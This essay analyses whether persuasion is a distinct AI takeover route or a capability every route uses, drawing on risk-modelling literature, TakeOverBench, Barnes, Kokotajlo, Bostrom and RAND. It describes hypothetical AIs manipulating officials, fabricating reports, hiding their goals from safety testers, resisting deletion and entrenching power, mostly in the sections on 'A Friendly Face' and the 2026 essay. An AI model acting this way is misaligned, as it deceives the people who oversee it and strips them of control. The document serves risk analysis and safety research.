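# Persuasion in AI takeover scenarios: a separate route or a capability that every route uses

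## Routes, capabilities and the purpose of a scenario list

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive and lasting power over human affairs against human wishes. Researchers write scenarios describing the steps by which an AI could get from a computer that people control to a position that people cannot reverse. A typical list of these scenarios has separate entries for cyberattack and weapons, often biological ones. Some lists add an entry for persuasion, where the AI gains power because people do what it wants.

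Not everyone thinks persuasion belongs on a list of takeover routes. An AI that wanted to start a pandemic might need to persuade someone to do the laboratory work, and an AI that wanted to leave its developer's network might find it easiest to deceive an employee. If so, persuasion is part of almost every takeover scenario, as planning is, and planning is rarely listed as a separate route.

### Terms

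Takeover overlaps with loss of control, a term more common in policy documents. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. It can be brief and local. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that a literal reading of the term would already cover a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions. Takeover is the most extreme form of loss of control. It also differs from misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm.

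A route is a kind of takeover scenario, named after the step that wins power. If an AI persuades a technician to make a pathogen and then holds the world to ransom with it, the scenario is weapons-led, even though it would have failed without the technician. A capability is something an AI system can do, whatever the purpose. An enabler is a capability that an AI would use in several routes and that need not win power by itself. Persuasion is an enabler in the pathogen example, but it could be the step that wins power in another scenario, so calling it an enabler does not rule out a persuasion-led route.

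Three words for influencing people nest inside one another:

- Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not. An AI adviser that wins a minister over to a policy with accurate figures has persuaded the minister.
- Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting people. A companion chatbot that feigns distress so that a lonely user will not delete it is manipulating the user.
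- Social engineering is manipulating a particular person into giving access, information or help in an attack. An AI that phones a help desk in the voice of an employee and gets a password reset has done this.

### What the lists are for

In risk analysis the list of scenarios is part of the definition of risk. Stan Kaplan and John Garrick, two of the field's founders, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? The answer is a set of triplets,

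R = {(sᵢ, lᵢ, xᵢ)}, for every scenario i,

where sᵢ is a scenario, lᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequences. The set has to be complete. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, later noticed an awkward result: different methods of drawing up scenarios give different sets for the same problem, so the risk itself would seem to depend on the method. They proposed to treat any list as an approximation to a "true" set that belongs to the problem, and they did not think the matter caused trouble in practice. With AI takeover it does cause some, because people put the lists to work.

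One use of a scenario list is to estimate risk. Researchers sent the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 people. The 75 who replied assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss) and divided their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. None of the five was named after persuasion, so a respondent who feared a persuasion-led takeover had to count it under one of them or under "other".

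Scenario lists also help people choose what to test and where to put defences. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break each scenario into a chain of events from hazard to harm. They then multiply how often something starts the chain, the probability that the whole chain runs, and the amount of harm that results. They argue that the exercise is useful even before anyone attaches numbers, because it shows where the uncertainty is largest, and so which evaluations would teach the most, and where a safeguard could block a whole pathway. If one capability makes a set of pathways possible, they suggest concentrating on that capability.

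If persuasion does unlock many pathways, that advice favours treating it as an enabler, but an analyst needs the list of pathways to find out whether it does. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about testing. They count persuasion among eight properties that contribute to loss of control and note that it also matters for misuse, so money spent on measuring it serves more than one purpose.

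### No overlaps and no gaps

For adding up risk, a good list has no overlaps and no gaps. If every possible takeover falls under exactly one heading, the total probability is the plain sum of the parts:

P(takeover) = P(s₁) + P(s₂) + … + P(sₙ).

When an analyst adds up the estimates for each route to takeover, the total will be too high if two headings overlap. For example, if an AI blackmails an official into opening a weapons laboratory, an analyst who lists the case under both "persuasion" and "weapons" counts the same takeover twice. The total will be too low if the list leaves out a route. A factor that several routes share makes each estimate harder to produce, but the estimates can still be added as long as the headings don't overlap.

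Scenario lists fall short in practice, both in AI and in other fields. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, found no consensus on what would make a set of scenarios comprehensive, even though a waste repository is far better defined than a general-purpose AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails, whereas frontier AI systems have general abilities and work in open-ended surroundings. They add that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries. The survey of researchers ran into both gaps and overlap. Its respondents put about a quarter of their probability on "other", which suggests a gap in the list, but at least a few of the scenarios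 they described there were variations on ones already listed.

Sorting scenarios by capability makes overlap almost unavoidable, because an AI attempting a takeover would use many of its abilities, and a single attempt would fall under many headings. Sorting by route avoids this only because each route is named after the one step that wins power. Even then, classifying an attempt requires judgement when two steps were equally decisive.

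### Nine capabilities

The best-known list of dangerous capabilities comes from Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper with 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and institutes. They wanted developers to test models for abilities that could lead to harm on an extreme scale, and they named nine:

- cyber-offence: finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and evading detection once inside
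- deception: building believable falsehoods, predicting their effect, and impersonating a human
- persuasion and manipulation: shaping beliefs, promoting narratives, and getting people to do things they otherwise would not, including unethical ones
- political strategy: the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence among many actors
- weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones
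- long-horizon planning: making plans of many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles
- AI development: building new AI systems or making existing ones more dangerous
- situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and whether people are training, testing or using it
- self-proliferation: breaking out of its local environment, earning money, buying computing power and running other AI systems

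The boundaries between the paper's categories are loose, and persuasion plays a part in most of them. The paper's description of self-proliferation includes "suborning an engineer", a form of social engineering, as one way of breaking out. Its example of weapons acquisition is a model that assembles a bioweapon with human assistance, and getting that assistance may take persuasion. Deception has its own entry, although much manipulation consists of deceiving people, and political influence is hard to picture without persuasion.

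None of this is a fault in the list as Shevlane and colleagues meant it. They called it non-exhaustive, left out generally useful skills such as understanding text, and expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities. They also noted that a user, hired workers or other AI systems could sometimes supply an ability that the model lacks. When the list is used to decide what to measure, overlap leads to little more than some duplicated testing. It becomes a problem when someone treats each capability on the list as a separate kind of takeover.

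### TakeOverBench

The website TakeOverBench is a useful case because it does this openly. Two organisations run it: PauseAI, which campaigns for a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to inform public debate about such risks. Otto (2026) announced the site in January 2026 in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. Its makers matched public benchmarks to the nine capabilities and linked the capabilities to four takeover scenarios they wrote themselves. The links below are from the TakeOverBench overview, with the longer lists shortened.

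| Takeover scenario | Capabilities it requires |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation "and 3 more" |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation "and 2 more" |
| Self-improvement | AI development |
| Collusion among AIs in powerful positions | Long-horizon planning, situational awareness, political strategy |

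Persuasion is thus both one of the nine capabilities and the name of a scenario. That scenario also requires cyber-offence and self-proliferation, so persuasion alone is not enough. At least four of its six required capabilities are also required in the weapons scenario. The two scenarios differ in how the AI takes over. In TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, it manipulates outcomes through communication, social engineering and long-horizon planning, whereas in the weapons scenario it gains access to weapons or to control systems that enable mass harm.

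The four headings also describe different aspects of a takeover. "Weapons" and "persuasion" name the means of winning. "Collusion" describes how many AIs take part and where they are. "Self-improvement" describes how an AI becomes capable. In TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving*, the process leads to autonomy, resources and influence, which the AI would still have to use somehow. A group of colluding AIs that had improved themselves could win by persuading people. That one takeover would fit three of the four headings, so nobody could safely add up probabilities across the list.

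The site's makers claim only that takeovers like these become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. Otto concedes that researchers have hardly studied the scenarios and do not know at what level each capability becomes dangerous. An early revision shows how much an AI's score depends on where that level is set. The site scores long-horizon planning by the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that an AI can complete half the time. It first set 100% at eight hours. Thomas Kwa of METR, the organisation that produced the measure, objected that METR's own rough figure for concern was 40 hours, and the site changed its scale within a week. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 12% on the new scale and would have scored about 60% on the old one.

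Persuasion is even harder to measure. As a proxy, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page uses MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word. The best score listed is 60%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model several generations old. Skill at this game is weak evidence of how well an AI could persuade a general or an electorate. The page has no benchmark for deception. The site's front page also omits deception, listing eight capabilities where the release post lists nine.

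### Lists sorted by other variables

Some lists avoid the problem by sorting scenarios by something other than the means of takeover. One common scheme uses three variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow gradually, whether one AI takes over or many do, and what unwanted goals the AIs pursue and how they acquired them. In the classic "brain in a box" story, a single system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In the "Production Web", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, many systems maximise industrial output over a longer period until they use up resources that humans need to survive.

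Sorting scenarios by speed and number of AIs comes much closer to avoiding overlaps than sorting them by capability, since a given takeover is either sudden or gradual. This scheme has no heading for persuasion, but persuasion still appears in the scenarios. In Critch's faster variant, the "Flash economy", the AI systems influence the news so that people stay pleased with how things are going. The scheme is a weak guide to defence, because an official who learns that a takeover would be fast and carried out by one AI still does not know whether to guard laboratories, data centres or ministries.

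Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research sorted scenarios by outcome. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They plotted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Eight fell in a middle band of great but containable damage, and the other four, all human extinction scenarios, fell in the top band. The researchers used the same damage estimate for both axes, so the plot is less informative than one with two independent measures.

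The researchers sorted scenarios by outcome because most involved several mechanisms, often cascading, which they found largely impossible to separate and categorise consistently. Yet one of their seven outcome categories, alongside war, pandemic and extinction, is "human manipulation", which contains a single scenario. Manipulation also appears as a means in their advice on safeguards, where they warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access and authority.

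The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, instead distinguishes passive from active loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues use this distinction to set their scope. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems, because they trust the systems or because competitors do the same, until oversight no longer works. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose oversight. Persuasion can fit both categories, because an AI that talked people into trusting it with their decisions would be acting against oversight, but from outside the result would look like a voluntary handover.

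### Four answers

No agreed list of takeover scenarios exists to settle where persuasion belongs. *Solving the Right Problem*, an ongoing review by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, starts from the premise that the field has no consolidated overview of how people have modelled existential risk from AI. For now, anyone compiling a list has four options.

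A scenario list can give persuasion its own route, on the view that influence over people could be the step that wins power. It can instead include persuasion as an enabler within other routes, which fits the expectation of Shevlane and colleagues that dangerous capabilities will work in combination. It can also leave persuasion out, as the schemes based on speed and number do, along with some companies' published safety frameworks.

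A list can also include persuasion twice, as both a capability and a scenario, as TakeOverBench does. Murray and colleagues come close to this by adopting the European Union's list of systemic risks, which treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate domains, although an AI that manipulated its way to power would belong in both. Listing persuasion twice does no harm on a checklist of things to test, but an analyst who adds up the probabilities will count some takeovers twice unless they specify which takeovers go under which heading.

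## The case for persuasion as a route of its own

People who list persuasion as a separate takeover scenario think an AI could gain power by getting people to do what it wants, and could keep it because those people run governments, armies and companies. The idea is old, but two essays, from 2020 and 2021, examined it at length. Both authors considered persuasion a serious danger, but neither was confident that it was a separate kind of takeover.

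### Two essays on persuasive AI

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo worried mainly about software that people would use on each other and on themselves. His examples included feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and a "coach" that studies someone's conversations with a target and suggests what to say next. He expected political and religious movements to use such tools to keep members as well as to recruit them. Larger movements have more money and data to improve the tools with, so he thought there would be fewer and stronger ideologies. He expected the change to be gradual and defences to improve too, but he still gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

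The essay's subtitle was "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can). A reader objected that the essay did not describe an AI takeover because no AI would end up in charge, though persuasion tools in human hands could worsen other risks or concentrate power among humans. Kokotajlo agreed that this part of the title was a mistake.

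He still defended two cases as takeovers. In the first, an AI with goals of its own persuades people to conquer the world for it. The soldiers, managers and engineers would all be human, and it would look like one group of people defeating the rest, but the AI would be in control. In the second, people use a persuasion tool on themselves until they become fanatics for some inhuman cause, though the tool has no goals of its own. He would call that a takeover too, though an unusual one. But if takeover means that AI systems hold the power, the second case doesn't qualify, because the fanatics hold it.

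In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) was also unsure whether persuasion was a threat of its own, an example of how hard alignment is, or just one of the ways the world could change. She estimated that the risk from persuasion, counted as a problem distinct from alignment, was about a tenth as large as the risk from alignment failure. She also estimated that persuasion would play a significant part, at the scale of whole societies, in about a quarter of the scenarios that resemble alignment failure.

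Barnes's case for treating persuasion as a separate route depended on timing. Once an AI can plan strategically over months, it is dangerous in many ways, and manipulation is "just one tool" it might use. Persuasion is a distinct threat only if AI systems become very persuasive well before they can plan like that. Barnes thought this might happen because persuasion is easier to train than long-term planning. A developer can find out within minutes or days whether a conversation changed someone's mind, and $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people earning $20 an hour.

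She estimated the chance that developers could build three kinds of persuasive AI at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods:

- 15% for an AI with an even chance of getting someone to trust it above all other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying
- 30% for a companion with about as much influence on a person's opinions as a charismatic partner
- 30% for an assistant that people believe on questions they can't check, because it has been right on the ones they can

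Barnes described these numbers as "very made-up". The time gap she had in mind now looks doubtful, because general-purpose models were already carrying out long tasks on their own by the time Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reported experiments in which AI systems persuaded people better than human experts did. The case for a separate entry for persuasion now has to hold for AI systems that can also plan.

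### Whom the AI would persuade

Recent supporters do mostly have such systems in mind, but they disagree about whom an AI would need to persuade. In an October 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that an AI much smarter than people could talk the person in charge of unplugging it out of doing so. That would remove an obstacle but would not by itself win the AI power. Hinton then went further, saying that someone who wanted the US Capitol invaded would not have to go there and would only need to be good at persuasion.

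*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that an AI would back several ambitious people at once, starting with the heads of AI companies, and put more effort into those who made progress. In *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an AI that can't yet take over by physical means builds a mass movement. As in past ideological takeovers, some followers would be true believers and others opportunists, so the AI would not need to convince everyone of the same thing.

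Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a danger in which AI models "accidentally take over the world" without setting out to persuade anyone, because society relies on systems that are smarter than people and that people don't understand. At the Federal Reserve's *Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he listed this danger separately from misuse by an adversary and from an AI that refuses to be turned off. His example was a US president who can't do better than follow ChatGPT's recommendation but can't really understand it.

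### A takeover in five stages

The short story *A Friendly Face* follows a persuasion-led takeover almost to the end. A team at the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wrote it to illustrate how an AI could get out of control, not to predict what would happen. They assumed that governments would not regulate AI effectively and that developers would not pause.

The scenario begins with an AI coming into wide use. A company called MegaAI builds Friendlyface, an assistant that advises people on their health, work and relationships. Friendlyface asks before it acts and isn't allowed to run the programs it writes. The safety team finds no bad behaviour, but can't rule out that the AI behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. Managers give the team four more weeks to find proof of deception, and then release the product. Millions of people sign up, and companies buy licences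 for their staff. Friendlyface now talks to people every day and learns about their lives. MegaAI could still withdraw it, and a court or regulator could order MegaAI to do so. Someone sues to stop the launch, but loses because MegaAI has complied with all consumer protection laws.

People then come to trust and depend on the AI because its advice is good. One tester says that Friendlyface saved her marriage. MegaAI's finance chief admits that Friendlyface writes all the emails, and that the job is now to read them each morning and say "send". Barnes's assistant would gain trust in the same way, by being right about things that people can check.

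*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, describes how people could come to act on an AI's word without checking it. In one example, a politician ignores the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen to the AI. When it eventually lies, the lie looks like its earlier claims that were surprising but turned out to be true. Anyone who relies on the AI could stop listening, but according to the essay, people who distrust a very capable AI will probably lose out to those who trust it. The managers of MegaAI, a fictional company in the essay, discuss their dependence on the AI at a retreat where electronic devices are banned, but they don't change how they work.

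The AI can then use this trust to influence officials or build a movement. In the story, MegaAI's rivals lose data and senior staff. A magazine finds some evidence that Friendlyface is responsible, but then a report appears that one of the magazine's journalists took money from a competitor. MegaAI fires the head of its safety team over documents that suggest secret dealings with rivals. Government officials worry about the company's power, but they value what the AI does for the economy and the military.

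The 2026 essay describes a single decision in more detail. An AI wants its politician to stop trusting a longtime adviser. Over a month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think tank publishes a report with graphs that appear to show the adviser's foreign policy suggestions were bad, and constituents send emails demanding action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and wrote some of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

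An AI that can do this can get decisions made and opponents removed. Legislators, judges, journalists and rival companies could still stop it, but only if they hear about the problem from someone they believe. Barnes thought there was probably a point of no return at about this stage, because once persuasive systems are common enough, whoever controls them can take over any effort to make AI truthful. She was thinking of human controllers, but a misaligned AI could do the same.

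The next stage is formal authority, which the AI might exercise through people who already have it. MegaAI's board members keep their positions but take "suggestions" from their assistants that read like commands. In Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a record of his talk at Davos, the historian Yuval Noah Harari raises the more direct possibility that countries will recognise AI systems as legal persons, which could hold property, file lawsuits and run businesses.

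If office-holders follow an AI's orders, the AI also gains the obedience of subordinates it has never persuaded. A soldier or civil servant can follow a minister's orders without knowing that the minister is following an AI's. Shareholders, voters and courts could still remove the office-holders, and subordinates could refuse their orders.

By the entrenchment stage, the AI no longer needs anyone to believe it. MegaAI builds highly automated factories and more data centres than its services require. Friendlyface comes to control its opponents' devices and bank accounts. Most opponents give up after a hint, and the others lose their jobs, go to prison or die in staged accidents. A few people attack data centres but do little damage, and nobody is left who could stop the AI.

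The story is useful for seeing the order of events, but it is weak evidence that they could happen. The lawsuits, the press, the safety team and the regulators all fail, though the outcome might have changed if any one of them had succeeded. The story also doesn't show the most important persuasion. Readers never learn what Friendlyface tells a judge or a minister, and the other characters can't tell how much of what happens is caused by Friendlyface.

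### Arguments for a separate entry

One argument for a separate entry is that command over people is itself power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to twentieth-century dictators, who could order their subjects to build whatever their armies needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI with the same authority could have people build machines that would end its dependence on them. One commenter asked what an AI would do with power if it could persuade anyone but still needed humans to run a civilisation. Another answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, get people to deploy robots faster, and then take over.

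That answer makes robots part of the takeover, but the AI would still get them through persuasion. The comparison with dictators has a bigger weakness. Many people obeyed Stalin out of fear or because it was their job, and he had police to deal with those who didn't obey. Persuasion helps explain how a leader gets the first followers and allies, but it explains much less about how the leader keeps control of a country. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that persuasion could win power than to the claim that the power would last.

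Supporters also argue that a persuasion-led takeover might happen without anyone breaking the law or hacking a computer system. Altman remarked that handing a decision to an AI might be right in each individual case. Police do not investigate people for taking good advice, and an AI could also help its allies find gaps in the law. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about small groups of people using AI to seize power, lists finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards among the ways advanced AI could help them.

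Harari compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who took over Britain after the British king Vortigern invited them to fight his enemies. The invitation was voluntary, as the adoption of AI is, but the mercenaries had an army. *A Friendly Face* also involves crimes, including murders and possibly forged documents. Even the politician in the 2026 essay is the victim of a fabricated report and fake letters, which would be illegal in many places.

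A takeover that stayed within the law would have to rely mostly on true statements, chosen to mislead. The essay suggests that AI persuasion would often work this way, by drawing attention to some evidence and leaving out the rest, but it offers little support for the claim. If the claim is right, the argument is a good one, because few laws require an adviser to mention every counterargument. There might be no offence to investigate until the AI had already gained authority.

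A takeover by persuasion would also have different warning signs. A security team looks for strange logins and data leaving the network, and weapons inspectors look for laboratories and materials. Neither would notice that ministers had stopped overruling their AI, or that several apparently independent reports all came from the same system.

Many signs of a persuasion-led takeover are also signs of a popular product. Altman said young people commonly felt that they couldn't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything that was going on. He found this worrying even if the advice was good, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT is trying to take over. A pattern in an AI's mistakes would be stronger evidence, for example if its advice was usually accurate but wrong whenever the question was how much authority to give it.

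People who treat persuasion as an enabler could also look for such patterns, but they would be more likely to look for persuasion inside other attacks, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. They could easily miss a gradual increase in deference across thousands of ordinary decisions.

The remaining argument is that when a danger isn't listed separately, nobody tends to be responsible for it. Companies have security teams to deal with intrusions, and governments have agencies to deal with pathogens, but it is unclear whose job it would be to notice that a cabinet had stopped disagreeing with its AI advisers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* offers a little evidence that persuasion is neglected. Its author ran tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, a detailed forecast of AI development, and thought that most participants underestimated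 how persuasive the AIs would be, though this is one person's judgement about systems that don't exist yet.

Many people already worry about persuasion in general. Kokotajlo noted in 2020 that many were raising the alarm about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms. Barnes expected the subject to get more attention than it deserved because it is linked to culture wars and fears about social media, so she wanted a higher standard of evidence. But nobody may be responsible for the narrower problem of an AI's influence over the people who are supposed to oversee it. A separate entry in a list of takeover scenarios could draw attention to that problem, but a government could also make someone responsible for it without changing any list.

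### Naming a route by its decisive step

The obvious objection to treating persuasion as a separate route is that a persuasion-led takeover requires much more than persuasion. Friendlyface also needs to make long-term plans, hide its goals and design factories. TakeOverBench includes long-horizon planning in its persuasion scenario. If a takeover needs all of these capabilities, naming the route after one of them seems arbitrary.

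The reply is that every route needs several capabilities and is named only for the step that wins power. One way to find that step is to identify when people lost the ability to reverse the outcome, and ask how the AI got past that point. Kokotajlo similarly dated an AI takeover to when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may be well before the AI is visibly in charge.

By this rule, a takeover can be persuasion-led even if it ends with robots and frozen bank accounts, as long as people had already lost the ability to stop it. The rule answers the objection but does not work well in every case.

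One difficulty is that the decisive moment depends on what people would have done. If MegaAI's managers and the government would never have turned against Friendlyface, whatever it did, then the AI had already won through persuasion by the time it controlled anyone's bank account. But if they would have acted in an emergency, and failed only because the AI controlled the systems they needed, the takeover was cyber-led. The events in the story would be the same in both cases.

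Sometimes two steps in a takeover are so closely connected that it makes little sense to call only one of them the route. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that wins over the head of an AI company. Since people everywhere use the company's models to write software, the AI could then put spyware almost anywhere, giving it an intelligence network to rival the US National Security Agency's. The AI needs persuasion to reach that position and cyber-offence to use it, so an analyst could reasonably call the scenario either persuasion-led or cyber-led.

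The rule is also less informative when an AI could have won in several ways. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* illustrates the problem, although it is a case of misuse, in which a human seizes power with the help of AI. In Alex Kastner's original version of the scenario, the CEO took power in a military coup. Kastner replaced the coup with a gradual political rise through persuasion, because he thought that a superintelligence able to control robots well enough to defeat the army could probably manage something less heavy-handed. Persuasion is the decisive step in the published version, so naming the route after it describes what happened. But if the public had been impossible to persuade, the CEO might have staged a coup instead, so a defence against persuasion alone might not have prevented the takeover.

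In Altman's accidental takeover, people hand one decision after another to the AI, often for good reasons, and there may be no single decision that gives it power over them. The AI's advice changes what people do, so the case fits a broad definition of persuasion. But "passive loss of control" describes it better than "persuasion-led", which would suggest a campaign to win people over, and Altman's account has no such campaign.

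## The case for persuasion as a capability every route uses

People who see persuasion as a capability that every route uses argue that however an AI tried to take power, it would need some people to help and others not to notice. To them, a separate entry for persuasion would be as odd as an entry for "money" in a list of ways to stage a coup. They may still fear persuasion as much as people who count it as a separate route.

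### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept abilities and scenarios apart in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The uses given here come from *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter:

- intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent
- strategising: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
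- social manipulation: escaping human control, winning support, and steering people towards the actions it wants
- hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control
- technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity: making money to spend on the takeover

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined, so an AI as persuasive as the best human politician would not have the superpower of social manipulation.

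Bostrom separately describes a takeover scenario in four phases. Researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself. It then becomes the main source of its own improvement and perhaps develops whichever superpowers it lacked. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping from human control if it has to. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps by killing people at the outset so that nobody can oppose it. The AI would use social manipulation mostly in the secret phase, when it has to look harmless, and might not use it at all in the last.

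The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats active loss of control as the result of several capabilities combined. One is deception, meaning behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the AI's aims and actions. Deception is narrower than persuasion, which can be honest.

Lists like these show that influence over people would be useful to an AI, but not that an AI would fail without it. Bostrom lists both social manipulation and hacking as skills an AI could use to escape human control, so an AI that was very good at one might manage without the other.

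### RAND's four requirements

A stronger claim comes from *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. Their study was about whether an AI could kill every human being, rather than about persuasion.

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer in Scientific American (2025), describes how a team of initial sceptics tested whether AI could cause human extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and they tried to disprove it. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society would not count. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed in causing extinction, not whether it would want to, and considered three threats that people commonly regard as existential: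 nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

They found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause human extinction. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. If an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely still leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and even strikes on the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

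The researchers also considered how an AI might bring about a launch. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, describes three ways. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might gain control without permission, most likely through computer networks, while safeguards were weak. Or it might deceive the people who decide, either through "soft" deception, such as messages about an adversary that make a strike seem necessary, or through "hard" deception, such as false technical data or signals.

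The team found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. They could not tell whether extinction was likely, but they could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. The team thought an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world.

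The climate case troubled the team most. Ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, although they were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it. An AI would have to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing while hiding its intent, its actions and their effects.

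From the three cases the researchers drew four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- *The objective of causing extinction.* None of the scenarios could happen by accident. Each takes a series of very difficult steps, and something has to keep pursuing the goal after society has started to collapse.
- *Control over key physical systems*, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals. An AI without it could plan an attack but not carry it out.
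- *The ability to survive without human maintainers.* As people died, the infrastructure that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would still have survivors to deal with.
- *The ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it, and to avoid detection.* The AI would depend on human help for some of the work, and people who discovered the plan early enough could stop it.

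Vermeer says the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. If that is right, persuasion is necessary in the weapons scenarios, and an AI that could neither deceive people nor get anyone to help it would fail at all three.

The finding carries some weight because the researchers were not looking for it. They chose threats for their physical destructiveness, and persuasion still ended up on the list of requirements. But because persuasion doesn't kill people directly, it could only appear in a study of ways to kill everyone as a means to something else. The study is therefore weak evidence against a persuasion-led takeover, in which people might all stay alive.

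The fourth requirement also combines several abilities that an AI could have separately. For example, an AI could avoid detection by deleting the records of its chemical orders, without persuading anyone. The three cases need persuasion to different degrees. An AI that broke into a launch system would not have to convince an officer, and capable robots could replace the human helpers in the pathogen case. The cases therefore support a somewhat weaker claim than Vermeer's: an AI would have to influence people or hide from them, and it would need more influence if it had fewer other abilities.

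### From extinction to takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory, one of the two organisations behind TakeOverBench, replied that RAND had set the bar far too high. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any time. It could, for example, order one part of the population to kill the rest, or give a small group a false reason to build the necessary weapons.

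The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to three threats, and that trying to guess the plans of something much more intelligent than us is an unpromising method. An AI might also use the media to manipulate people's beliefs until they stopped resisting, or steal money and hire helpers.

The Observatory's main point stands, even though RAND chose extinction on purpose and never claimed that lesser disasters were tolerable. If control comes first and makes extinction easy, then the difficulty of killing everyone without first having control is little evidence of how likely extinction is. The Rotterdam example is less helpful on what control itself requires. The Dutch army was already losing to a stronger one when the bombers came, and the Germans then threatened to bomb Utrecht too. The threat persuaded Dutch commanders because they had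 seen the bombers. The example shows how few deaths it can take to force a surrender, but it doesn't show how a conqueror makes its power last, since German control ended after five years when foreign armies arrived.

RAND's four requirements are less demanding when the aim is takeover. The AI would not need to intend to kill anyone, since any goal that power helps achieve could be reason enough to seek it. It would not need to control launchers and chemical plants if the people in charge of them did what it wanted. It would not need to survive without human maintainers, at least at first, because they would still be alive and working. It would need to hide its intentions only until people could no longer reverse what it had done.

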